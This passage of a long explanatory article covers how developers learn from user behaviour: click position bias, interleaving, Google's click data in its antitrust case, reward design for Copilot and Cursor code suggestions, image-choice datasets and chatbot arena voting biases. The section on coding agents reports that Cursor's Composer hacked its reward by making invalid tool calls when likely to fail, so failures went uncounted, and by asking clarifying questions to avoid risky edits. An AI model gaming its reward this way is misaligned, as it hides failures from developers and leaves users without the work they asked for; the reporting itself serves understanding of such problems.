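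The search engine also has to estimate how often people examine each rank, usually without an eye tracker. It can do this by moving the same page between ranks at random. If the page gets three times as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 5, the weights should differ by a factor of three, as they do here. This difference in clicks includes the effects of both attention and users' trust in the search engine, whereas eye tracking measures only attention. The Cornell students looked at the first two results about equally often, so weights based on their eye movements would not have corrected for the extra clicks the top result got from users' trust in Google.

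Weighting clicks can't correct for a page that the search engine never shows. The weight is one divided by the probability that a user examines the page, and when that probability is zero, the weight is undefined. A search engine therefore has to show low-ranked pages occasionally, just as a developer has to try out an assistant's alternative answers on users.

### Interleaving two rankings

Suppose a search engine has an old ranking system, A, and a new one, B. For the wine stain, A ranks a cold-water guide first, then a salt guide, a carpet-cleaning firm and a forum thread. B ranks a video first, then the cold-water guide, a rug maker's advice and the salt guide. An A/B test would show A's list to some users and B's to others. Interleaving combines them into one list, in a common version as follows:

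1. A coin flip decides which system goes first. Say A wins. A adds its top result, the cold-water guide, and B adds its top result, the video.
2. Another coin flip decides who goes first in the next round. Say B wins. Its two highest results are already in the list, so it adds the rug maker's advice. A then adds the salt guide.
3. The user sees a single list, with no sign of which system supplied which result.
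4. The user opens the video and the rug maker's advice. B supplied both, so B wins this search by two clicks to none.
5. The search engine repeats this over thousands of searches and counts the wins. If the systems are equally good, each should win about half of the searches that don't end in a tie.

The coin flips give both systems the top position equally often, so position bias evens out over many searches.

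The main advantage of interleaving is that each user serves as their own point of comparison. Some people click on many results and others hardly click at all. In an A/B test, these differences add noise, because one group may happen to contain more heavy clickers. In an interleaved list, a heavy clicker gives extra clicks to both systems, and the habit cancels out when the search engine subtracts one count from the other. A user's threshold cancels out in the same way when they compare two answers.

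An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose people make 10 clicks a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10 between people, and B would raise the average to 10.1. An A/B test needs about 160,000 people for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Suppose instead that the same people see interleaved lists and divide their clicks between A and B in the ratio 10 to 10.1. The difference between one person's clicks on A and on B then has a standard deviation of only about 3.2, the square root of 10. The expected difference also falls, to 0.05 clicks, because the two systems share the same 10 clicks. Even so, the test needs only about 16,000 people, a tenth as many.

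The real advantage may be larger, for the same reason that LASER's three ranking methods got such similar clicks. People who see only a mediocre list will still click on the best result in it, so two systems can get similar numbers of clicks even when one is better. When results from both are on the same page, people can skip the worse ones.

Airbnb, the accommodation-booking company, reports that interleaving is about 50 times as fast as A/B testing. Company figures for interleaving and related methods go as high as 100 times, depending on the method and on what the company measures. Companies reported these figures for their own products, so they may not apply elsewhere. The speed is especially useful to a business like Airbnb because people seldom book holidays, so an A/B test that counts bookings can take a long time. But interleaving can't show whether a new ranking makes people book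 more or come back next year, because every user sees a mixture of both rankings. Companies therefore use it to pick the most promising candidates and then run A/B tests on those.

### What a single answer leaves out

An assistant's developer can't interleave two answers about the rug this way. Alternating their sentences would produce nonsense, and a user who followed the result couldn't tell the developer which answer had helped. If each user sees only one answer, the developer has to compare versions of the assistant between groups of users, with the noise that interleaving removes. On the figures above, that would take ten times as many people, even if the assistant's users did something countable as often as search users click.

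When an assistant gives only one answer, its developer has no skipped results from which to infer preferences. This removes position bias, but it also removes the click data that the developer would correct for that bias. When someone rephrases a search query, their next click identifies a result they liked better, but someone who rephrases a question to an assistant may read the second answer and leave without indicating whether it was better.

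### How much Google's clicks are worth

The best public evidence on the value of click data comes from the antitrust case against Google. Judge Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, September 2025) sets out this evidence and quotes a Google document that describes what the company gets back from each search as "crystal-clear user feedback: this search result is better than that one". The feedback is plentiful, but the eye-tracking studies suggest that it is less clear than that.

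Navboost, one of Google's main ranking systems, counts the clicks that web results have received for each query. A witness called it a "memorization system" and "just a giant table". Glue, another Google system, does the same for everything on the results page, including maps and images. Navboost uses 13 months of data from Google's users, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

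The difference matters most for rare, or "long-tail", queries. A table of past clicks is no help with a query that nobody has made before. According to Google's documents, long-tail queries make up about a third of all searches and 90% of distinct ones. In an analysis of 3.7 million phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Assistants face the same difficulty when they search the web. Turley, a witness from OpenAI, estimated that slightly more than half of what ChatGPT's users want depends on long-tail queries.

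Yet a better model can make up for a lot of missing data. Google's RankEmbed matches queries to pages by meaning, so it can find a suitable page even if the wording differs. Someone who types "merlot on my Berber carpet" can benefit from what the model has learned from other people's searches about red wine and rugs. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models, and the results were better, particularly for rare queries. If those earlier models used something like Navboost's thirteen months of data, a hundredth would equal about two months of Bing's data, an amount Bing already has.

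RankEmbed still learns from clicks, along with scores that Google pays people to give to search results. Mehta found that language models had reduced the need for user data, but that there was no evidence they had replaced it. RankEmbed suggests that the developer of an assistant might learn a lot from a small number of users' choices, provided that the model can generalise from them and that paid raters fill some of the gaps.

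The Allcott study, which Mehta discusses in a footnote, estimated small gains for Bing from Google's very large set of data on rare queries. Bing's click-through rate, the share of people shown a link who click it, would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. The study also includes an estimate, labeled more speculative, that Bing's market share would change by roughly one percent.

Mehta gives a reason to think the study understates the benefit. The study covered only searches in desktop browsers, where Bing is already about as good as Google. The data might help Bing more on phones, where it is much worse than Google and handles 1.3% of queries against Google's 95%. Smaller search engines would probably also gain more than Bing, since a system learns more from its first few million clicks than from the next few million. The measure is also a problem, because LASER's users clicked at much the same positions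 whether the ranking was good or bad. A small change in clicking therefore doesn't rule out a larger change in quality.

### What has become of the data-sharing order

The data-sharing order covers the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, but not the models that Google built with it or the scores from its paid raters. Mehta also planned to cap the number of times each competitor could get new data, so that competitors would have to develop their own systems.

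Privacy protections may limit the value of the data more than the cap does. A search about a rare illness could identify someone in a small town even without a name attached. One standard protection leaves out any query that fewer than a set number of people have made, but rivals need those rare queries most. When Google shared search data under European rules, its privacy filters removed 99% of queries, according to testimony that the US District Court for the District of Columbia cites. The order leaves a technical committee to work out how much detail Google can safely keep in the data.

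Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing requirements in the meantime. It argued that if it handed over trade secrets and then won its appeal, it could not get them back, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states also appealed, as Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports, because they thought the remedies were too weak.

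In May, Mehta refused to suspend the requirements, but only because data sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that in October Google urged the court to throw out the monopoly verdict. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google gets the verdict overturned, it will presumably not have to share the clicks.

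## Code suggestions and image grids, which still offer a choice

Code editors and image generators produce something new for each user, as an assistant does, while search engines return pages that other people wrote. But people using code editors and image generators still make choices as they work. A programmer accepts a suggested line or types a different one, and someone generating an image picks one of several.

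### A suggestion or your own typing

Suppose a programmer starts to write a function that calculates a discount, and the editor shows a suggestion for the rest in grey. The programmer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or ignore it and keep typing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft counts these outcomes for Copilot, its coding assistant. Microsoft also counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes, because programmers often accept a suggestion and then delete it.

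A programmer who sees a code suggestion chooses between accepting it and typing something else. Accepting it shows only that it seemed better than typing. A fast typist with a clear plan may reject a line that a beginner would accept, so acceptance depends partly on how good a suggestion must be for that user to take it. This threshold cancels out when one person compares two answers, because it applies equally to both.

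In other ways, these signals are much better than a thumbs-up. They take no extra effort, and every suggestion gets a response, even if the programmer only ignores it. When the programmer types something else, the editor can also record what they preferred, whereas people who dislike a chat assistant's advice seldom write out better advice. Microsoft trains on such recordings by replaying an editing session and treating the programmer's actual next edit as the right answer.

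In *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, Dong (2024) reports that learning from changes to the text in the editor improved code completion at his company, Augment Code, about as much as doubling the model's size. The improvement was measured on the company's own benchmark.

An ignored suggestion is hard to interpret, and explicit dismissals are rare. In one of Microsoft's experiments, users of the existing system dismissed 2.4% of suggestions in grey text and 6.9% of those in more obtrusive formats. Some of this difference may be due to the formats. When Microsoft stopped showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals fell by 22% even though the model hadn't changed.

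### Why Cursor's model learned to stay silent

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary behind Copilot, at first trained its model to get the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to the company's *The road to better completions*. Rewarding the total number of acceptances instead would encourage the model to make suggestions constantly, because it would not be penalised for rejected ones.

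Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, penalised rejections as well. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it trained Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

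0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns a higher average reward by showing nothing whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. A suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance earns −0.15 on average, while one with a 60% chance earns 0.35. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer is about to do, and a wrong guess would only distract them. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

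The usual alternative is a separate filter that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion. Copilot had one in 2022, which apparently withheld suggestions that scored below 15%. Filters can be quite accurate. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites work by researchers affiliated with GitHub whose filter withheld 25% of the completions that the model generated, and users would have rejected 95% of those. Cursor instead wanted a model that wouldn't produce the bad suggestions in the first place. Its training works as follows:

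1. Cursor releases the current version of Tab, which varies its behaviour somewhat at random, so that users also see some suggestions it would normally withhold.
2. It records which suggestions users accept and reject, and calculates the rewards.
3. It adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards less so.
4. It releases the new version and starts again, because the old data describes suggestions that the new version might not make. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes one and a half to two hours.

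The code suggestion model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before. The new model would make 790 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 303. The number of useful suggestions would hardly change, but unwanted ones would fall from 700 to 487.

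GitHub got a similar result without using live acceptances as the reward. It trained Copilot's next-edit model on editing sessions recorded by volunteers, then had a large AI model grade its suggestions. In A/B tests of the November 2025 release, the model showed suggestions 24.5% less often and users accepted them at a 26.5% higher rate. An AI grader can replace some of what Cursor learned from users' choices, but GitHub still used those choices to decide which version to release. None of the nearly thirty other candidates it tested over the summer was good enough.

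### When accepted code is wrong

Suppose the discount function looks right but rounds every price down. The programmer accepts it, and the company's accountant finds the error three months later. The editor's log shows that the programmer accepted the suggestion and that it was still in the code five minutes later, which is about the best outcome the log can record.

Gong and colleagues concluded that records of what users accepted and rejected are useful but don't establish that an edit is good enough to train on. They had an AI judge check each example, compared its verdicts with users' choices, and revised its instructions 24 times. Users' choices thus help correct the judge, which supplies much of the reward.

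Users' choices also did not reveal some obvious faults. In one round of A/B tests, two versions of the model met all the numerical criteria, but further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, put new lines in the wrong place and duplicated code. Gong and colleagues then wrote 19 test cases based on known failures, which later versions had to pass before they reached users.

### Coding agents in live use

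A coding agent carries out a whole request, such as adding online booking to the carpet cleaner's website, by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, described in March 2026 how the company trains its agent, Composer, on live use. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor reports that it can repeat the process and release a new version as often as every five hours.

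Composer also found two ways to hack its reward. One involved tool calls, which an agent makes to open a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task, and the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

The other hack was for Composer to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Sometimes a question is the right response, just as Tab is sometimes right to show nothing. But the reward did nothing to limit the questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

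Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less convincing for the clarifying questions, since Cursor's own monitoring caught that problem. Their argument also assumes that the reward reflects what users want, which it didn't in either case.

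Most companies probably don't update their agents this quickly. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes the use of feedback on coding agents as still largely offline, meaning that developers extract it from old logs and use it in the next round of training. The team did this with 125,528 sessions, in which an AI judge labelled each of the user's replies as positive, negative or neutral. The team then trained one model to imitate everything in the sessions and another to move away from work that had drawn a negative reply. The second solved 28.1% of the tasks on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for the first. Leaving the work that users disliked out of the training made the results worse, apparently because even a failed attempt contains a lot of useful code.

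### Picking from a grid of images

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a cat asleep on a rug and gets four pictures. If they download the third, the developer can infer that they preferred it to each of the others, which gives three pairwise comparisons, but not how the others compare with each other. All four pictures fit on one screen, so the developer, unlike a search engine's, doesn't have to guess how far down the user looked. If the generator arranges the pictures at random, position bias also evens out over many grids.

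What the user does with a picture affects how much the developer can infer:

- **Enlarging** is much like clicking on a search result. It shows that the picture looked promising, but the user may enlarge it to count the cat's legs and find five.
- **Asking for variations** suggests that the user prefers this picture to the others but isn't satisfied with it yet.
- **Downloading** is probably the strongest sign of approval, since the user seems to want to keep the picture. But some people download several and decide later, and others take a screenshot, which the developer can't see.

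If the user ignores all four images and rewrites the prompt, the developer can infer that none was good enough. An assistant's user can also rephrase a question, but then the developer learns only that one answer failed.

### Pick-a-Pic

Companies that run image generators usually keep such data to themselves. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web app to collect a public version, described in *Pick-a-Pic*. A user typed a prompt and got two images, then picked one or declared a tie. The app replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user could keep choosing until they changed the prompt. The picks were explicit feedback, because the app asked for a preference. But unlike a thumbs-up, a pick immediately got the user another image.

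The app gathered 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users, about 150 each. Kirstain and colleagues used 583,747 of them to train PickScore, a reward model that scores how well an image suits a prompt. They tested it on 500 other prompts, each from a different user. PickScore predicted the user's choice with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people who looked at the same images and 56.8% for random guessing. Random guessing scored above 50% because a correctly predicted tie earned a full point, and a tie in only the prediction or only the user's choice earned half a point.

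Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but with 500 examples a lead of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. The people were also the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the user had in mind. Their poor performance may be the more interesting result. If onlookers do only moderately better than guessing, a developer that pays annotators to compare images will miss much of what its users want.

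Similarly, a rival model trained on about 25,000 choices by real users reached 66.7% on this test, while one trained on 136,892 comparisons by paid workers reached 61.1%. The models also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that users' choices are more useful. The real users' choices came from a Discord community for image generation and covered about 98,000 images, according to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), so people typically chose from about four images.

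PickScore also learned to score attractive pictures highly. It often chose a better-looking image than CLIP did, and sometimes one less faithful to the prompt. (CLIP is a model that measures how well an image matches a text.) A user who asks for a cat asleep on a red rug may pick a beautiful picture in which the cat is awake. Perhaps the user didn't care whether the cat was asleep, or perhaps the light on its fur distracted them. The pick is the same in both cases, and a generator trained on many such picks could become worse at following instructions.

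Researchers still train image generators on these choices. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a later version of the dataset with 851,293 pairs of images. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses it to learn individual tastes. The dataset links each choice to an anonymous user, so the researchers could set aside 50 choices from each of the 631 most active users and use the rest to predict them. One weakness is that the images came from generators that were current in 2023, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, so a generator trained on them in 2026 learns which of two old images people preferred. Cursor, by contrast, collects new choices every time it changes its model.

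### The effort of choosing

People can judge four pictures in a few seconds, and seeing four makes them more likely to find one that is good enough. If each picture has a 30% chance of being good enough, the chance that at least one of four is good enough is 76%. Users would therefore want the grid even if the developer learned nothing from it.

A second written answer adds less than a second image or code suggestion and takes longer to review. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word answer about the wine stain takes a minute and forty seconds to read, and a second answer of the same length would double that. Both would probably recommend cold water and warn against rubbing, so the user would have to hunt for the differences. To find out which advice was better, they might have to test each answer on a separate stain.

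A programmer can check a one-line code suggestion in a second or two, and the editor shows only one at a time, so deciding whether to accept it hardly interrupts their typing. Dong notes that ChatGPT and Gemini ask users to choose between two answers side by side, and argues that this works for chat but would disrupt coding. If an agent has changed ten files, comparing two versions of its work could take most of an afternoon. Cursor expects agents to work for hours before the user returns. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

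## Side-by-side answers shown to annotators and users

Few users would read two long answers every time they ask a question, so developers of text assistants have mostly paid annotators to compare answers. Developers also occasionally show some users a second answer, and they can use comparisons from public websites where visitors volunteer to compare models.

### Paid annotators

OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT with much the same method as an earlier model, InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the company used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote ideal answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, so the contractors were usually judging answers to somebody else's question.

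An annotator ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers gives a preference for every possible pair, which makes

K(K − 1) / 2

pairwise comparisons. Suppose an annotator ranks four answers about the wine stain in the order cold water, salt, soda water, bleach. Cold water then beats the other three, salt beats soda water and bleach, and soda water beats bleach, which makes six comparisons. Nine answers give 36. OpenAI had about 33,000 prompts for this stage, so it must have had somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

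These comparisons give less information than the same number of separate ones. If an annotator ranks cold water above salt and salt above bleach, the preference for cold water over bleach follows. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings, so picking one conveys at most as much as 18 or 19 yes-or-no choices. All the comparisons for a prompt also depend on one person's taste. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the quirks of its training examples too closely. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together.

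People preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences it learned were those of "mostly our labelers and researchers". For ChatGPT, the comparisons came from conversations that OpenAI's own trainers had with the chatbot. The trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and OpenAI gives this as one reason the first ChatGPT was so wordy.

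### AI judges and automatic checks

AI has since taken over much of the comparing, partly because it costs so little. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5, or about 1.3 cents each. GPT-3.5's agreement with the majority of three people was 60.5%, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person. In October 2024 Arena, the company behind the best-known public site for comparing AI models, wrote that developers optimise most language models with an AI judge or a reward model that approximates human preferences. A reward model may itself have learned from human comparisons, so those hadn't disappeared. GitHub and Alibaba also use AI judges for coding.

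*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety, so their judgments aren't necessarily better than an annotator's.

For some tasks, developers don't need comparisons. A program can check whether the final answer to a maths problem is right, or whether code passes its tests, and the developer can use the result as the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely this way, and after the model's release in January 2025, automatically checked rewards became a standard way to train models to reason. But DeepSeek still used a reward model for general requests, because a program often has nothing to check in the answers, as with advice about a rug that the developer will never see.

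Labs seldom publish how much of their training relies on each kind of reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the judging humans still do. There is still a market for human votes, at least for testing. Arena began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses in September 2025 and reports that its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million within eight months.

### ChatGPT's two-response screen

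ChatGPT users occasionally get two responses to a question and a request to pick one. *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the request: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Another wording, quoted in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, tells users they are giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT.

OpenAI tracks these choices in its A/B tests, but it is less clear whether it also trains on them. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI mentions training on thumbs ratings but not on side-by-side choices. The phrase "Help make ChatGPT better" could refer to testing or training. OpenAI has published little about how often the screen appears or how many people answer, so outsiders can't estimate how much it learns from these choices.

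Google does something similar in AI Studio, its website for developers. Google says users may occasionally see two responses to a prompt and that their choices show which outputs people find most helpful.

ChatGPT also used to ask users who requested a new answer whether it was better than the first, worse or the same, according to Ibrahim's *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*. The question sometimes appeared even when the first answer had failed to load, so there was nothing to compare. These comparisons would also have over-represented bad first answers, since people seldom ask for another answer when they like the one they have. According to a forum reply in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a new answer now replaces the old one, so users can no longer switch between them.

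### Public arenas

Anyone can compare AI models on Arena, a site that began as Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley, then became LMArena, and took its current name in January 2026. A visitor submits a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). Arena then uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each AI model.

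Unlike paid annotators, the voters wrote the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a section of the site for assistants that search the web. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the users 68% of the time when ties were left out, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Onlookers in Pick-a-Pic did about as well at predicting which picture someone else would choose, though the scoring differed slightly.

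Arena's visitors vote far more often than assistants' users are thought to rate answers. Search Arena collected 12,652 votes from 24,069 conversations in seven weeks, or about one for every two conversations. But the site is meant for comparing models, and Willison describes its visitors as enthusiasts. By June 2026, Arena as a whole had over ten million monthly users and had collected more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though many of them were ordinary chats with one model.

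Since March 2026, Arena has also shown users a second answer in 10% of those chats, and it began counting their votes in May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These users are more like ChatGPT's, because they were talking to one model when the comparison appeared. Arena had to correct for two biases in their votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The second bias could mean that people like an answer that sounds like the rest of the chat.

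Arena now relies less on votes to rank agents. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard that also ranks agents on users' behaviour, including whether they download the files an agent produces, ask it to try again or express disapproval.

### What voters reward

People who compare answers tend to prefer the longer one. On a rival site run by Scale AI, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users there also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed the model was thinking harder.

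Chatbot Arena's operators, a research group called LMSYS, tried to separate style from substance in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula, and similar terms for headings, bold text and lists:

P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B + g × d)

Here d is the difference in length between two answers divided by their combined length, then rescaled so that one unit is a typical difference, and g measures how much voters respond to d. Because of the division, 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. Before rescaling, d is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

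LMSYS estimated g at 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each kind of formatting. If two models are equally good but one gives answers that are one unit longer, the model with longer answers should win about 56% of the time. That small advantage can raise a model many places on a crowded leaderboard. After LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

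Tone also matters. Arena had an AI model classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some visitors asked the models to insult them.

On Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues found that people preferred answers with more citations. They used AI to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more likely to be preferred (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). A page about how vineyards make red wine would apparently help an answer about removing a wine stain from a rug about as much as a carpet-cleaning guide would. This suggests that few voters opened the links to check them.

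Some of these preferences may not be mistakes. A long answer may be better because it explains more, so adjusting for length could penalise a model for being helpful. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that randomised trials would be needed to settle it. A preference for answers with irrelevant citations is stronger evidence of bias, since the citations don't help the reader, although those answers might be better in other ways. *Style Over Substance* (2025) offers more direct evidence, reporting that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

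### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, where it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the version Meta released to the public lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. The public version ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Wiggers's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

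The arena's operators said in a reply quoted by Willison that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons to show what voters had liked, and tightened their rules.

The Decoder reports that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth with the style adjustment on. That adjustment covered length and formatting but not tone, and the model dropped again when Arena later adjusted for sentiment and emojis. Such corrections remove only effects that someone has thought to measure. A developer who trains a model on votes can find other effects, much as training Cursor's Composer revealed flaws in its reward.

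Developers can also get a higher score through luck. By April 2025 the arena had run over 300 pre-release tests of models. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. A company that publishes only that version will look better than it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with proprietary models tend to have higher top scores, and that these scores appear to rise with the number of models a company releases. Luck may be part of the reason, but companies that release many models may also be better at making them.

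### Whether ratings and comparisons agree

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the answer that wins a side-by-side comparison also usually gets the higher rating, as it should if ratings and comparisons measure the same thing. For 500 pairs of answers, people rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and people separately compared the two answers side by side.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
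| Ratings and comparison gave the same result | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but the comparison was a tie | 17.5% |
| Ratings and comparison had opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two formats give different results about 60% of the time. But most of those differences involve a tie, and many ties probably reflect answers that were almost equally good. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

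People also disagree when they all use the same format. Annotators who compared the same answers agreed 62.7% of the time, counting a tie called by only one of them as half an agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. So changing the format may add little to the disagreement already found between people.

Another result from Bansal and colleagues is harder to attribute to chance. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the answers picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, and those picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the two sets did about equally well. With 553 prompts, the 5.9-point gap is only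 about twice its standard error, but the pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 judged the answers.

The formats might differ because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the torn dictionary and $19 for the intact one. People who saw only one offered $20 for the torn dictionary and $24 for the intact one. Hsee argued that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

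Something similar could happen with an assistant's answers. An answer that never mentions the age of the stain may seem complete until the user sees another that does. A friendly tone, by contrast, is easy to notice in a single answer. Comparisons are useful because they can reveal what an answer leaves out. But they also make it easier to notice that one answer has six citations and the other has two, which might explain some of the biases in the arenas. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers in their comparisons, but they limited every answer to 128 tokens, so none could be very long.

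### What a second answer costs the reader

Showing users two answers gives them extra reading they didn't ask for. *Stupid Feature* complains of two answers that differed only in a capital letter, and of having to choose between two wrong ones. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user objects to scrolling through long answers in narrow boxes and losing concentration in the middle of a problem. The user who wanted to opt out writes, "I simply delete the chat when this appears." A few forum posts can't show how common these reactions are. But if the busiest users skip the comparisons, or click at random to get rid of them, the developer will learn mostly from people with time to spare.

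Scale AI lets users decline a comparison before they see either answer, so the quality of the answers can't affect who agrees to take part. Users can also say that both answers are good or both are bad, which the developer couldn't learn from an ordinary comparison.

The two answers may also contradict each other. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the passages and rated the AI's capacity.

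People who saw conflicting passages thought less of the AI. Their average comprehension was about the same as that of people who saw no conflict, but it was slightly better when Lee and colleagues adjusted for how many of the passages were correct. The benefit was clear for people who read two passages but not for those who read three, some of whom said they had gone with the majority. One participant wrote that the conflict "forced me to stop and consider the information".

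Conflict between passages also made people less willing to change their minds. When all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people who had started with a different answer adopted the AI's. When one passage out of three disagreed with the others, only 38 of 54 adopted the majority's answer. This kept some people from adopting a wrong answer and others from correcting one. When every passage was wrong, 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one, compared with 11 of 16 when one passage was right. When every passage was right, 36 of the 38 people who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one, compared with 27 of 38 when one passage was wrong.

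The usefulness of a second answer depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A user who sees one answer gets a wrong one 10% of the time, with no warning. A user who sees two answers gets two wrong ones 1% of the time, but 18% of the time gets one right and one wrong and has to work out which is which. In practice, a model often repeats its mistakes, so comparing two answers from the same model would reveal fewer of them.

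Developers have a commercial reason to avoid showing conflicting answers. Lee and colleagues estimated from their data that, at every level of accuracy, people would think most highly of an AI model when they saw only one passage.

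## AI answers in web search and the clicks they remove

Search engines have traditionally given people ten links and left them to sort out conflicting answers. In 2024, Google began putting a single written answer, an AI Overview, above the links for some searches. Results pages now appear both with and without this answer, so web search is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of how a single answer affects user feedback.

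### How many clicks disappear

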